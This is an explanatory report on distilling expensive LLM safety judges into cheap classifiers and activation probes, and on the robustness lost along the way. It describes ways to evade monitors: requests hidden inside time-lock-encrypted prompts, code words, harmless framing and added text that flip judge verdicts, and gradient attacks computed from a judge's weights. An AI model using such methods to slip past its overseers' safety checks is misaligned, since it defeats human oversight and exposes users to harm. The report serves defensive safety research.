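# What robustness is lost when expensive safety judges are distilled into cheap classifiers

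## What a distilled safety classifier is

Companies that offer AI chatbots and coding agents check conversations for misuse, such as a user asking for help with a biological weapon or an agent breaking into someone else's server. The best checker available is often another large language model, called a judge, that has been prompted or fine-tuned to decide whether a request or response is harmful. A distilled safety classifier is a much smaller model trained to reproduce a judge's verdicts. This training is called distillation, and in it the judge is the teacher and the small model is the student.

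Safety judges are distilled mostly to save money. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warned that checking every interaction with a model as capable as the one it guards could double the cost. A smaller judge is cheaper but still adds a substantial amount. Using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen traffic for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of running the service by about 25%, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches. In August 2026, the company put the overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20%, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). Judges also add delay, which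 matters most for agents that take many steps in a row.

### From judge to student

Distillation has four steps: collect conversations, have the judge label them, train the student on the labels, and set a threshold, the score above which the student raises a flag. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes all four in unusual detail. The paper's Iris Cyber Probe monitors Beam, a Reflection AI model, for help with cyberattacks. Language models produced every label in the probe's training data.

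The training set held 52,387 conversations. A little over half came from deployment, and about a third came from a campaign in which an automated attacker tried to get harmful help from a model. Outside vendors supplied the rest. The judge split each conversation into chunks that covered one request, action or explanation. It answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk, using several model calls. Where an answer was uncertain, it moved on to narrower questions or followed both branches, and it labelled the chunk only if every branch ended in the same verdict. This produced about 1.04 million labelled chunks, of which roughly 234,000 were harmful.

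That much deliberation would be too expensive for any provider to run on live traffic, but distillation needs it only once, in advance. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in held-out conversations, while Kimi K3, a large language model making a single call per chunk, detected 72.7%. The probe could do better because it had learned from the more deliberate workflow, not from Kimi K3's single-call judgments. The test also favoured the probe, since the test labels came from the same workflow that had trained it, and at those settings it flagged more harmless chunks as well (10.8% against 7.2%).

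For the training step, the usual loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) combines two terms. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, who distilled an 8-billion-parameter judge into a 435-million-parameter student, used this form:

loss = (1 − λ) · KL(p ‖ q) + λ · BCE(c, q)

Here p is the teacher's probability that a case is harmful, q is the student's, and c is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. The second is binary cross-entropy, −c·ln q − (1 − c)·ln(1 − q), which grows as the student assigns less probability to the label. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and Lee and colleagues set it to 0.5.

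The student can learn from the teacher's probability, called a soft label, as well as from a yes-or-no verdict, called a hard label. Suppose the judge gives a case a score of 0.7. With a cut-off at 0.5, the hard label is 1, which no longer shows how uncertain the judge was. The KL term alone would train the student to output 0.7, and the cross-entropy term alone would train it to output 1. With λ at 0.5, the combined loss is smallest at 0.85, the average of the two. If the label c comes instead from an existing dataset that marks the case as harmless, the target is 0.35, halfway between the dataset's label of 0 and the judge's score of 0.7.

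There is little evidence that soft labels train better students than hard labels, even though they carry more information. Lee and colleagues got their best results with hard labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models, found that soft labels from a larger classifier and hard labels from the study's data-generation process led to similar performance.

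### Three kinds of student

Some students are text encoders, small models that take in a whole passage at once and return scores instead of writing text. Lee and colleagues used one. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents another, with 0.3 billion parameters, and compares it with judges of 7 to 27 billion. Those judges write their verdicts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, whereas the encoder needs a single pass. GLiGuard handled up to 16 times as much traffic per second as the judges, with delays up to 17 times shorter.

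The second option is a small language model, which works like the judge but has fewer parameters. A provider can choose the size to fit its budget. In their work on representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues trained four such models, which cost roughly 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the largest model.

Activation probes reduce compute the most. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input. The guarded model has already done the heavy computation of interpreting the text, so the probe only has to classify the result. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products. The Iris probe is more elaborate, with about 350,000 parameters and a running memory of earlier tokens, but it is still tiny.

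In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much computation a linear probe saves on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. By their figures, the model has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers in each. A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times as many.

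Distillation reduces the cost of running a classifier by a smaller factor than it reduces the computation. When the Iris probe shared hardware with the model it guards, output fell by 4.8% at 64 simultaneous users and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but the system then needed five processors instead of four. The student in *HarmAug* used 0.6% of its teacher's operations per token but cost 26% as much. A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and running it requires access to that model's internals.

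### Error rates and thresholds

A classifier can miss harmful conversations or flag harmless ones, and a table of counts shows how unequal these two errors can be. For example, a hypothetical service might have a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
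| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases missed, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Recall is the share caught, 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged, 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 90 out of 10,089, or less than 1%. For every harmful case it catches, the service would interrupt about 111 innocent users.

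Halving the false negative rate would catch five more harmful conversations a day, while halving the false positive rate would spare about 5,000 harmless ones. Harmful traffic is so rare that almost all the system's visible errors are false positives. Providers therefore tend to fix a tolerable false positive rate first and accept the resulting recall. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question that resembles an attack.

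A stricter threshold catches less harmful content. The 93.1% figure for the Iris probe comes from a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data, the set held back for tuning. At a limit of 1%, recall on harmful chunks drops to 65.0%, so a recall figure is nearly meaningless without its false positive rate. That rate also varies with the type of harmless traffic. The 5% setting flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations in the main test set but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

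Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting one number that summarises performance across all thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises recall against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful case scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision against recall. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common harmful cases are in the test set, because precision does. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, the classifier in the table would flag 90 of the harmful ones and 1 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. The F1 score, also common in this field, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, so it too depends on the share of harmful cases.

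A classifier can have a high AUROC but perform poorly at the thresholds that providers use. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 for probes on real conversations unlike their synthetic training data, about the same as medium-sized language-model monitors. The probes therefore rank cases well, but this figure doesn't show how many they would catch at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In the Iris experiments, the probe had a higher AUROC than any of three language-model judges on a set of single cybersecurity requests, yet all three beat it when Alfano and colleagues counted only false positive rates below 10%. To avoid this problem, the representation re-use study measured the area only between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

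### Four sources of loss

When a student misses an attack that a good judge would have caught, the ability to catch it may have been lost at any of four points, each of which needs a different fix.

The judge may have made a mistake that the student then learned. A researcher could isolate these inherited errors by training one student on the judge's labels and an identical one on careful human labels for the same conversations, then testing both against human labels. Fidelity, the rate at which student and judge agree, does not measure inherited errors, because a copied mistake counts as agreement. Students do not repeat every mistake. Alfano and colleagues manually reviewed chunks that their probe had flagged but their judge had labelled harmless, all from conversations with harm elsewhere in them. Many appeared to contain harmful content, but the flags still counted as false positives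 because the probe was scored against the judge's labels. Chunks on which the judge could not settle were left out of both training and testing, so the published figures omit some of the hardest cases.

A student may also be too small to represent the distinctions its teacher makes. Testing this means varying only the student's size while keeping the labels and inputs fixed. Lee and colleagues did this within one family of encoders, and average AUPRC rose from 0.76 at 71 million parameters to 0.84 at 435 million.

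Robustness can also be lost when the student sees too little of the conversation. It may receive only the latest turn, only the model's reply, or a text cut short to fit its input limit. A reply in code words looks harmless without the request that set up the code. A clean test would compare the same student's performance on full conversations and on fragments. Anthropic's researchers made a similar comparison when they replaced separate checks on prompts and replies with one classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt. Their hired attackers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt, but the old reply classifier was also a smaller model, so the added context may not explain the whole improvement. The length of the training examples matters too. When Kramár and colleagues added very long prompts to the short ones used to train one type of probe, the share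 of attacks it missed inside very long prompts fell from 88% to about 1%, though training cost 22 times as much.

Finally, the policy may change after training. A judge such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives the written policy with each case, so an edit to the policy takes effect at the next verdict. An ordinary classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from labelled examples, and OpenAI notes that it must be retrained when the policy changes. One could measure this loss by having the judge relabel a test set under the new policy, then comparing the old student with one retrained on new labels. GLiGuard partly addresses the problem, since its input includes the names and descriptions of the categories to look for. But Zaratiana and colleagues present this as a way to combine tasks the model already supports, which is less than following a newly written policy. Even so, OpenAI found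 that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its policy-reading judge.

Many studies of small classifiers involve no distillation. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short attack prompts labelled by cybersecurity experts. The representation re-use study used synthetic examples that Claude models wrote to fit either the permitted or the restricted categories of a written policy. Experiments like these measure what a provider loses by using a small classifier, but not what it loses by training that classifier on a judge's labels. The soft-label comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++* comes closer to measuring the second loss, since the same kind of probe did about as well with a larger classifier's scores as with labels from the data-generation process. But the two sets of labels were not independent, because Constitutional Classifiers themselves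 learn from synthetic data of this kind, and an error in that data could have reached the probe by either route.

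## What theory and earlier distillation research predict

High agreement between a student and its judge on ordinary traffic offers little protection against attackers, because they search for inputs on which the student fails and send those. Disagreements that are rare in ordinary traffic can therefore be common under attack.

### The disagreement bound

A short calculation gives the worst case. Let P(x) be the probability of an input x in traffic like the training data, and Q(x) its probability among attacks. Suppose that student and judge disagree on a set of inputs D, which makes up a share ε of ordinary traffic. Suppose also that attacks make no input more than B times likelier, so that Q(x) ≤ B · P(x) for every x. Adding up over the inputs in D gives

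Q(D) = Σ Q(x) ≤ B · Σ P(x) = B · ε

If the student and the judge agree on 99% of ordinary traffic, ε is 1%. If an attacker can make any input up to 50 times as likely (B = 50), disagreement under attack can reach 50 × 1%, or 50%. An attacker can reach this limit. Out of 10,000 equally likely inputs, the student and the judge would disagree on 100, each with a probability of 0.01%. Raising each of those probabilities to 0.5% would make the two disagree on half of all attempts. Once B reaches 100, the bound is 100%, so it no longer limits disagreement. If attacks include text that never occurs in ordinary traffic, no finite B exists.

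Overall agreement is an especially weak measure when harm is rare. In the hypothetical service described earlier, 100 of a million daily conversations were harmful, so a student that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect judge on 99.99% of conversations. It would still miss every request from someone who sends only harmful ones. Harmful requests are 10,000 times more common in that person's traffic than in the service's overall traffic, which multiplies the student's disagreement with the judge by the same factor, from 0.01% to 100%.

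ε is more informative when measured only on harmful cases, as the share that the judge catches but the student misses. The student's miss rate under attack is then at most the judge's miss rate under the same attacks plus B · ε.

Learning theory's guarantees for distillation also concern average performance. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) bounds the student's generalisation gap, the difference between its expected loss on new data and its loss on the training data. The bound is the teacher's gap plus a term that grows as the two training processes diverge. It assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, but an attacker can choose inputs from outside that distribution.

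### When robustness carries over

A student inherits its teacher's robustness if two conditions hold on the attacked inputs. For a harmful request x, let N(x) be all the variants an attacker could send. Let t and s be the teacher's and student's scores, with a shared threshold τ.

1. The teacher has a margin: t(x′) ≥ τ + m for every variant x′ in N(x).
2. The student stays close: |s(x′) − t(x′)| ≤ d for every such variant, with d smaller than m.

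Then s(x′) ≥ t(x′) − d ≥ τ + m − d > τ, so the student flags every variant. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a teacher that never scores a variant below 0.8 has a margin of 0.3. A student that stays within 0.2 of the teacher never scores a variant below 0.6. Ordinary distillation trains the student to match the teacher at x and at any variants in the training data, but the loss doesn't constrain the student's scores on the rest of N(x).

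Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, studied image classifiers, where an attack changes pixel values by small amounts. They found that the student would also have to match the teacher's gradient, the rate at which the output responds to each pixel. Close to a given image, a network is often nearly linear, so its output is roughly its value at that image plus the change multiplied by the gradient. A student that matches its teacher's value and gradient at that image will therefore give nearly the same output after a small change. Ordinary distillation matches only the values, so a student can agree perfectly with its teacher on an image and diverge as soon as the pixels change.

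Shao and colleagues proved that a student that perfectly matches both is at least as robust as its teacher, provided that both networks are linear throughout the region where the teacher is robust. They also derived a bound that needs no such assumption. For any change e of size at most δ,

|L_s(x + e) − L_t(x + e)| ≤ γ_s + γ_t + L_s(x) + L_t(x) + δ · ‖∇L_s(x) − ∇L_t(x)‖

Here L_s and L_t are the losses of the student and teacher, and each γ is the largest error of the linear approximation within the region. The last term is the mismatch between gradients, and it grows with the size of the attack. Adding a penalty for that mismatch to the distillation loss raised the share of ImageNet photographs that a student still classified correctly under attack from 1.5% to 37.5%.

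This is harder to apply to a safety classifier. An image researcher can define N(x) exactly, for instance as every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 8 steps out of 255. The variants of a harmful request can't be defined so exactly, because a person can translate it, reword it or spread it over several turns. Testers can sample these variants but cannot cover them all, so the two conditions remain a goal for text, but no one can fully verify that a classifier meets them.

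### Defensive distillation

Researchers once hoped that distillation would itself make classifiers robust. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a student network on the soft labels of another network of the same size. The method trains both networks at a high temperature, then runs the student at temperature 1. The temperature is a number that divides a classifier's raw scores before its last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. Raw scores of 5 and 0 give probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7% at temperature 1, but 51.2% and 48.8% at temperature 100.

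The team tested attacks on 100 images from each of two datasets, trying to make the classifier assign each image to each of the nine wrong classes. The attacks' success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

Within a year, Carlini and Wagner slightly modified a standard attack and fooled the distilled MNIST network on 96.4% of images (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, 2016). In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they reached a 100% attack success rate on both datasets under each of three measures of how much an attack changes the image.

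Carlini and Wagner also explained the earlier results. Training at temperature 100 divides the student's raw scores by 100, so the student learns scores about 100 times larger than usual to compensate. At temperature 1, those scores produce probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that they get rounded off, and the gradient rounds to zero. Existing attacks used the gradient to choose which pixels to change, so they stalled. Papernot and colleagues had measured gradients up to 10^30 times smaller and concluded that the network was less sensitive to its input. But adversarial images still existed, although by some measures they required somewhat larger changes. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, Carlini and Wagner found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the change needed to fool the network.

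Teacher and student were the same size, so this episode doesn't show how compression affects robustness, but it is relevant to how safety classifiers are tested. The 0.45% figure came from an attack that no one had adapted to the new defence. A low success rate for a static set of jailbreaks against a safety classifier could be misleading for the same reason.

### Training students on attacked inputs

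In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tested whether a small student keeps the robustness of a large teacher. Their student, MobileNetV2, has 2.3 million parameters, while the teachers, ResNet18 and WideResNet, have 11.2 million and 46.2 million. Except for a few used for comparison, the teachers had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. The team measured robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly after an attack tailored to that network has altered them.

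Ordinary distillation preserved robustness inconsistently. On CIFAR-10, a student distilled from ResNet18 using only clean images reached 38.21% robust accuracy, compared with its teacher's 44.46%. A student of the larger WideResNet reached only 5.46%, compared with its teacher's 45.75%. This second student was more accurate than its teacher on clean images (92.49% against 84.41%), so a test on those alone would have missed the loss of robustness.

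For each training image, the team's own method finds the small alteration that most increases the student's loss. It then trains the student to give the same answer on the altered image as the teacher gives on the original. The table compares the two methods by robust accuracy.

| Dataset and teacher | Teacher | Student, ordinary distillation | Student, robust distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 44.46% | 38.21% | 50.22% |
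| CIFAR-10, WideResNet (trained with a variant called TRADES) | 56.61% | 21.69% | 50.42% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 28.36% | 1.30% | 27.64% |

Most of this gain seems to come from training on attacked images rather than from the teacher. MobileNetV2 reached 46.90% on CIFAR-10 through adversarial training with no teacher at all. Even a ResNet18 teacher with no robustness (0.0%) produced a student with 44.61% under the new method. A good robust teacher added a few points. The new method increased training time from about 5 hours to 41, though a faster version reached 37.07% in the original 5. Shao and colleagues also could not get the new method to converge on ImageNet, which is far larger than CIFAR-10.

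Goldblum and colleagues also varied the weights in a mixed loss like the one described earlier, which combines the teacher's scores with separate labels. Under ordinary distillation, a student trained only on the ResNet18 teacher's scores had a robust accuracy of 38.21%. This fell to 9.65% when labels received 5% of the weight and to 2.73% when they received half, while accuracy on clean images rose from 76.86% to 92.14%. Lee and colleagues weighted scores and labels equally in *HarmAug*. Text classifiers may behave differently, but a test on ordinary inputs would not reveal this kind of trade-off.

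More recent work has focused on why some robust teachers produce fragile students. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) compared many teachers and found no consistent trend by architecture, so the usual explanation, that the student is too small for its teacher, cannot be complete.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, proposed a more specific mechanism. A large teacher may be confident about an image because of a feature that the student cannot represent. The student can then match that confidence only by memorising noise specific to the image, which an attacker can exploit. For a simple two-layer network, Lee and Chung proved that a teacher that is confident about such images leaves the student's error under attack near 50%, the level of guessing between two classes, while with an uncertain teacher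 the error approaches zero. They also trained 60 models at each of four network sizes, in six different ways, and looked for CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 failed to learn robustly. Of the 50,000 images, they found 8,979 for the smallest network and 1,559 for the largest.

The experiments on real images agree with the theory. Across five distillation methods, students of a teacher that was confident on the unlearnable images averaged 40.68% robust accuracy, while students of a teacher that was uncertain on them averaged 50.59%. Their accuracy on clean images was almost the same, at 84.33% and 85.10% respectively. Across a wider set of teachers, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students.

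If the same mechanism operates in text, soft labels have an advantage that tests on ordinary data would not show. Hard labels assign full confidence to every case, including those the student has no way to work out. Leaving out cases on which the judge is unsure, as Alfano and colleagues did for the Iris probe, would not solve this, because the problem comes from cases that are easy for the judge but too hard for the student.

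Two other 2026 papers aim for certified robustness, a mathematical proof that no change below a given size can alter the classifier's answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) builds on work that Goldblum and colleagues began. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) trains the student to match the teacher's internal features. Such proofs require a precise limit on what the attacker may change, and rewritten text has no such limit.

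### The fidelity gap

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that students often don't match their teachers closely. If they did, all of this would matter less, because a tiny ε leaves an attacker little to exploit.

For a small network on MNIST, fidelity on test images exceeded 99%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a student identical in size to its teacher agreed with it less than 80% of the time. When the teacher was a group of five networks, agreement reached 86% with the best of many data-augmentation schemes. Fidelity was also low for classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative, so the problem also occurs with text and with only two classes.

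The student and teacher had the same architecture, so size could not explain the gap between them, and more training data helped only a little. The main cause was the training process. One student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training data after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Perfect agreement was possible, because the student could have had the same weights as the teacher. When Stanton and colleagues started the student's weights part of the way toward the teacher's, the student reached nearly 100% agreement, but training from a random start reached a worse solution. A provider whose student disagrees with the judge therefore can't assume that a larger student will fix the problem.

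Agreement figures can also overstate how much a student has learned from its teacher. Two unrelated classifiers that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of cases. Stanton and colleagues checked for this by comparing a teacher with students trained on the outputs of a second, independent teacher. Those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. A provider could run the same check with two judges.

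A student that matches its teacher more closely does not always perform better. When teacher and student had the same architecture, extra training data raised fidelity but lowered accuracy, because the less faithful student had been outperforming its teacher. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance on reasoning tasks. Low fidelity therefore does not prove that a safety classifier detects poorly, but it does mean that tests of the judge's robustness cannot replace tests of the classifier's.

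### Compressed language models on hard inputs

The experiments closest to safety classification compare large and small text classifiers on inputs chosen to be difficult. Language models often rely on shortcuts. For example, a model may judge that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, tested compressed versions of BERT, a text encoder with 109 million parameters, on ordinary test sets and on sets built so that such shortcuts fail.

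DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT with 66 million parameters, scored 82.3% on the ordinary sentence-pair test, 1.9 points below BERT. On the hard set it scored 51.2%, 8.6 points below BERT's 59.8%. Guessing would give about 50% on the hard set, so DistilBERT lost nearly all of BERT's modest ability there. On a fact-checking task, DistilBERT similarly lost 1.7 points on ordinary inputs and 7.0 and 4.1 points on two hard sets. On a third task, recognising duplicate questions, DistilBERT lost no more on the hard sets than on the ordinary one. BERT itself scored only 48.9% and 34.7% on those hard sets, so it had little robustness to lose.

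Pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting parts of it, caused losses that did not show up on ordinary tests. Du and colleagues removed 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. Accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs stayed within 0.2 points of the original, but accuracy on the hard set fell by 4 to 6 points. When they deleted individual weights in another experiment, the gap between easy and hard examples grew from 16.1 points with 40% of the weights removed to 22.7 points with 85% removed.

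Most of this loss seems to come from the models' smaller size rather than from distillation. Du and colleagues also tested two 66-million-parameter models made without distillation. They compared every model with BERT using a ratio that exceeds 1 when the model's drop from ordinary to hard inputs is steeper than BERT's. The distilled models averaged about 1.16, and the two undistilled models scored 1.13 and 1.16. The team concluded that the compression process plays a significant part, but these differences are small. Unlike a distilled safety classifier, which copies verdicts on the task itself, DistilBERT copied a general language model and then learned each task from human labels.

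### An impossibility result for filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that examine prompts before they reach a language model and run faster than the model. For any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough to be unpredictable, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts, about as fast to run as the innocent one, that meet two conditions. The adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell them from innocent prompts. If such a filter flags 1% of innocent prompts, it will therefore flag only about 1% of the adversarial prompts.

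The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but slow to solve, however many computers work on them at once. In the standard example, the solver must square a number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n each time. Whoever made the puzzle knows the two primes whose product is n and can use them to take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that no one else can, though they have not proved it.

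In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle. Encrypted text looks like random digits, so the attacker can use it in place of the random choices a language model makes when it writes, which hides the request in an otherwise ordinary prompt. The specially built target model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle to decrypt the request, and follows it. A filter that runs for less time than the puzzle takes to solve cannot detect the hidden request.

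This rules out a general method for building, from outside any given model, a working prompt filter that uses less computation than the model does. A distilled text classifier is such a filter, and so is a judge that uses much less computation than the model it guards. The theorem therefore limits both, but it doesn't measure the difference between them.

The paper also has theorems for stronger filters, under stronger conditions. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or publishes a key that attackers can use, no filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly, any practical amount of time) can detect the prompts. Another theorem covers filters that check the model's output, even ones with more computing power than the model, but it applies only where the harm in an output is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is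 easy to see. Such a filter could still catch plainly written weapon instructions, even if the request for them was hidden.

The main theorem also doesn't cover activation probes, because it assumes the filter has no access to the model's internals. A probe reads values the model has already computed, which may include the result of decoding a hidden request. The proof therefore doesn't show that probes are insecure, though they may be.

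The theorem shows only that *some* model defeats every faster filter, so it does not settle how well practical filters perform. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived, since no one trains a chatbot to search its prompts for puzzles and obey what it finds. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform, through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case. A milder version of this asymmetry could arise in practice if a request is written in a code or rare language that a capable model understands and a small classifier does not. Finding out how often such requests succeed requires experiments.

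Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, proved a different kind of limit, which doesn't rely on cryptography. For a model that can output any text, a perfect filter exists only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every possible text whether it breaks the rules. If the policy is undecidable, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts. But those texts can make up a negligible share of real traffic, and Amer and colleagues say that their results set no minimum for the average error rate. The limit holds for any filter, however large, so it applies equally to an expensive judge and to the student trained on its labels.

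## How reliable expensive judges are against human labels

A student can lose only the robustness that its judge had. Researchers test a judge by collecting language models' responses to harmful requests, having people label each response as harmful or harmless, and counting how often the judge agrees with the labels. Three recent audits did this under difficult conditions, and each found judges that failed badly. Most of the judges were open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, which need far more compute than a probe but are much weaker than the best judge a provider could use.

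### Changes of style and added text

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four dedicated judges, meaning models fine-tuned to classify harm. The test used 100 responses, half of them harmful, from a human-labelled set introduced by *JailbreakBench* (2024). Another language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, a news report or a story, keeping its meaning. People who relabelled the rewritten responses agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had not removed the harm.

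The largest shift was in the false negative rate of the judge from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, which rose by 0.24. This judge missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. Rewriting responses as lists made little difference for any judge.

The team then attacked the judges by adding text to the responses while leaving the harmful content in place. The table shows the share of harmful responses each judge missed.

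| Judge | Original responses | Rewritten as stories | Worst of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

Each harmful response counts for two percentage points here, so only the smaller differences could be chance. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses, but it missed every harmful response under two of the three attacks. HarmBench's judge held up best, but its miss rate rose to 94% when the added text was much longer. The simplest attack barely affected these four judges, but it cut the accuracy of Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge, from 89% to 10%.

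Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found a similar divide between HarmBench's judge and three small chat models prompted to act as judges. Gao took harmful responses that each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless framing around them. At least one of four framings reversed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases for the chat models but only 3.4% for HarmBench's judge. The framings were a few sentences long, which may be why HarmBench's judge did better here than against the long additions in *Know Thy Judge*. It did much worse against an attack computed from its own weights, which reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the reversed cases and, after settling five disagreements, agreed that all 80 responses were still harmful. In two of those five, an opening refusal had also misled one of the checkers.

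### Judges that flag too much or too little

Before attacking the judges, Gao compared them with majority human labels on 596 responses. The precision and recall figures imply that about 270 (45%) were harmful. The same figures also give the attack success rate (here, the share of responses judged harmful) that each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success rate |
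|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (13 billion parameters) | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The dedicated judge flags too many harmless responses, while the prompted chat models miss too many harmful ones. However, Gao did not tune the prompts, and models this small are poor stand-ins for an expensive judge. The research organisation FAR.AI tested a stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, on responses from current commercial models for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The judge's verdicts matched 89.0% of 600 human labels. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless responses but missed 23.6% of harmful ones, and 33% of those in biology. Like Gao's chat models, it erred towards missing harmful responses, though much less severely, partly because a response counted as harmful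 only if it passed on three separate scores.

Some dedicated judges flag too little. In *AnchorRep* (2026), Llama Guard had a precision of 84.7% but caught only 55.5% of successful attacks, and in *Know Thy Judge*, ShieldGemma missed half of the unaltered harmful responses. A provider can't predict from a judge's type alone whether it will flag too much or too little, so the provider has to check the particular judge.

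### Accuracy close to chance

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the worst figures for judge reliability in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They argue that attacks produce responses unlike those used to validate judges, for three reasons. Attacks can distort a response's wording (attack shift), models write differently (model shift), and some subjects are harder to judge than others, as subtle propaganda is harder than open violence (data shift). To measure these effects, they ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and collected 6,642 human labels.

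They then tested four dedicated judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. HarmBench's judge was right as little as 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unaltered harmful requests, and its accuracy reached 58% on a larger Gemma model's responses. A different threshold would not have helped much, because the AUROC of another judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B's responses, depending on the attack. Average accuracy across judges was below 60% and rose to 70% when the team kept only the 41 requests easiest to judge.

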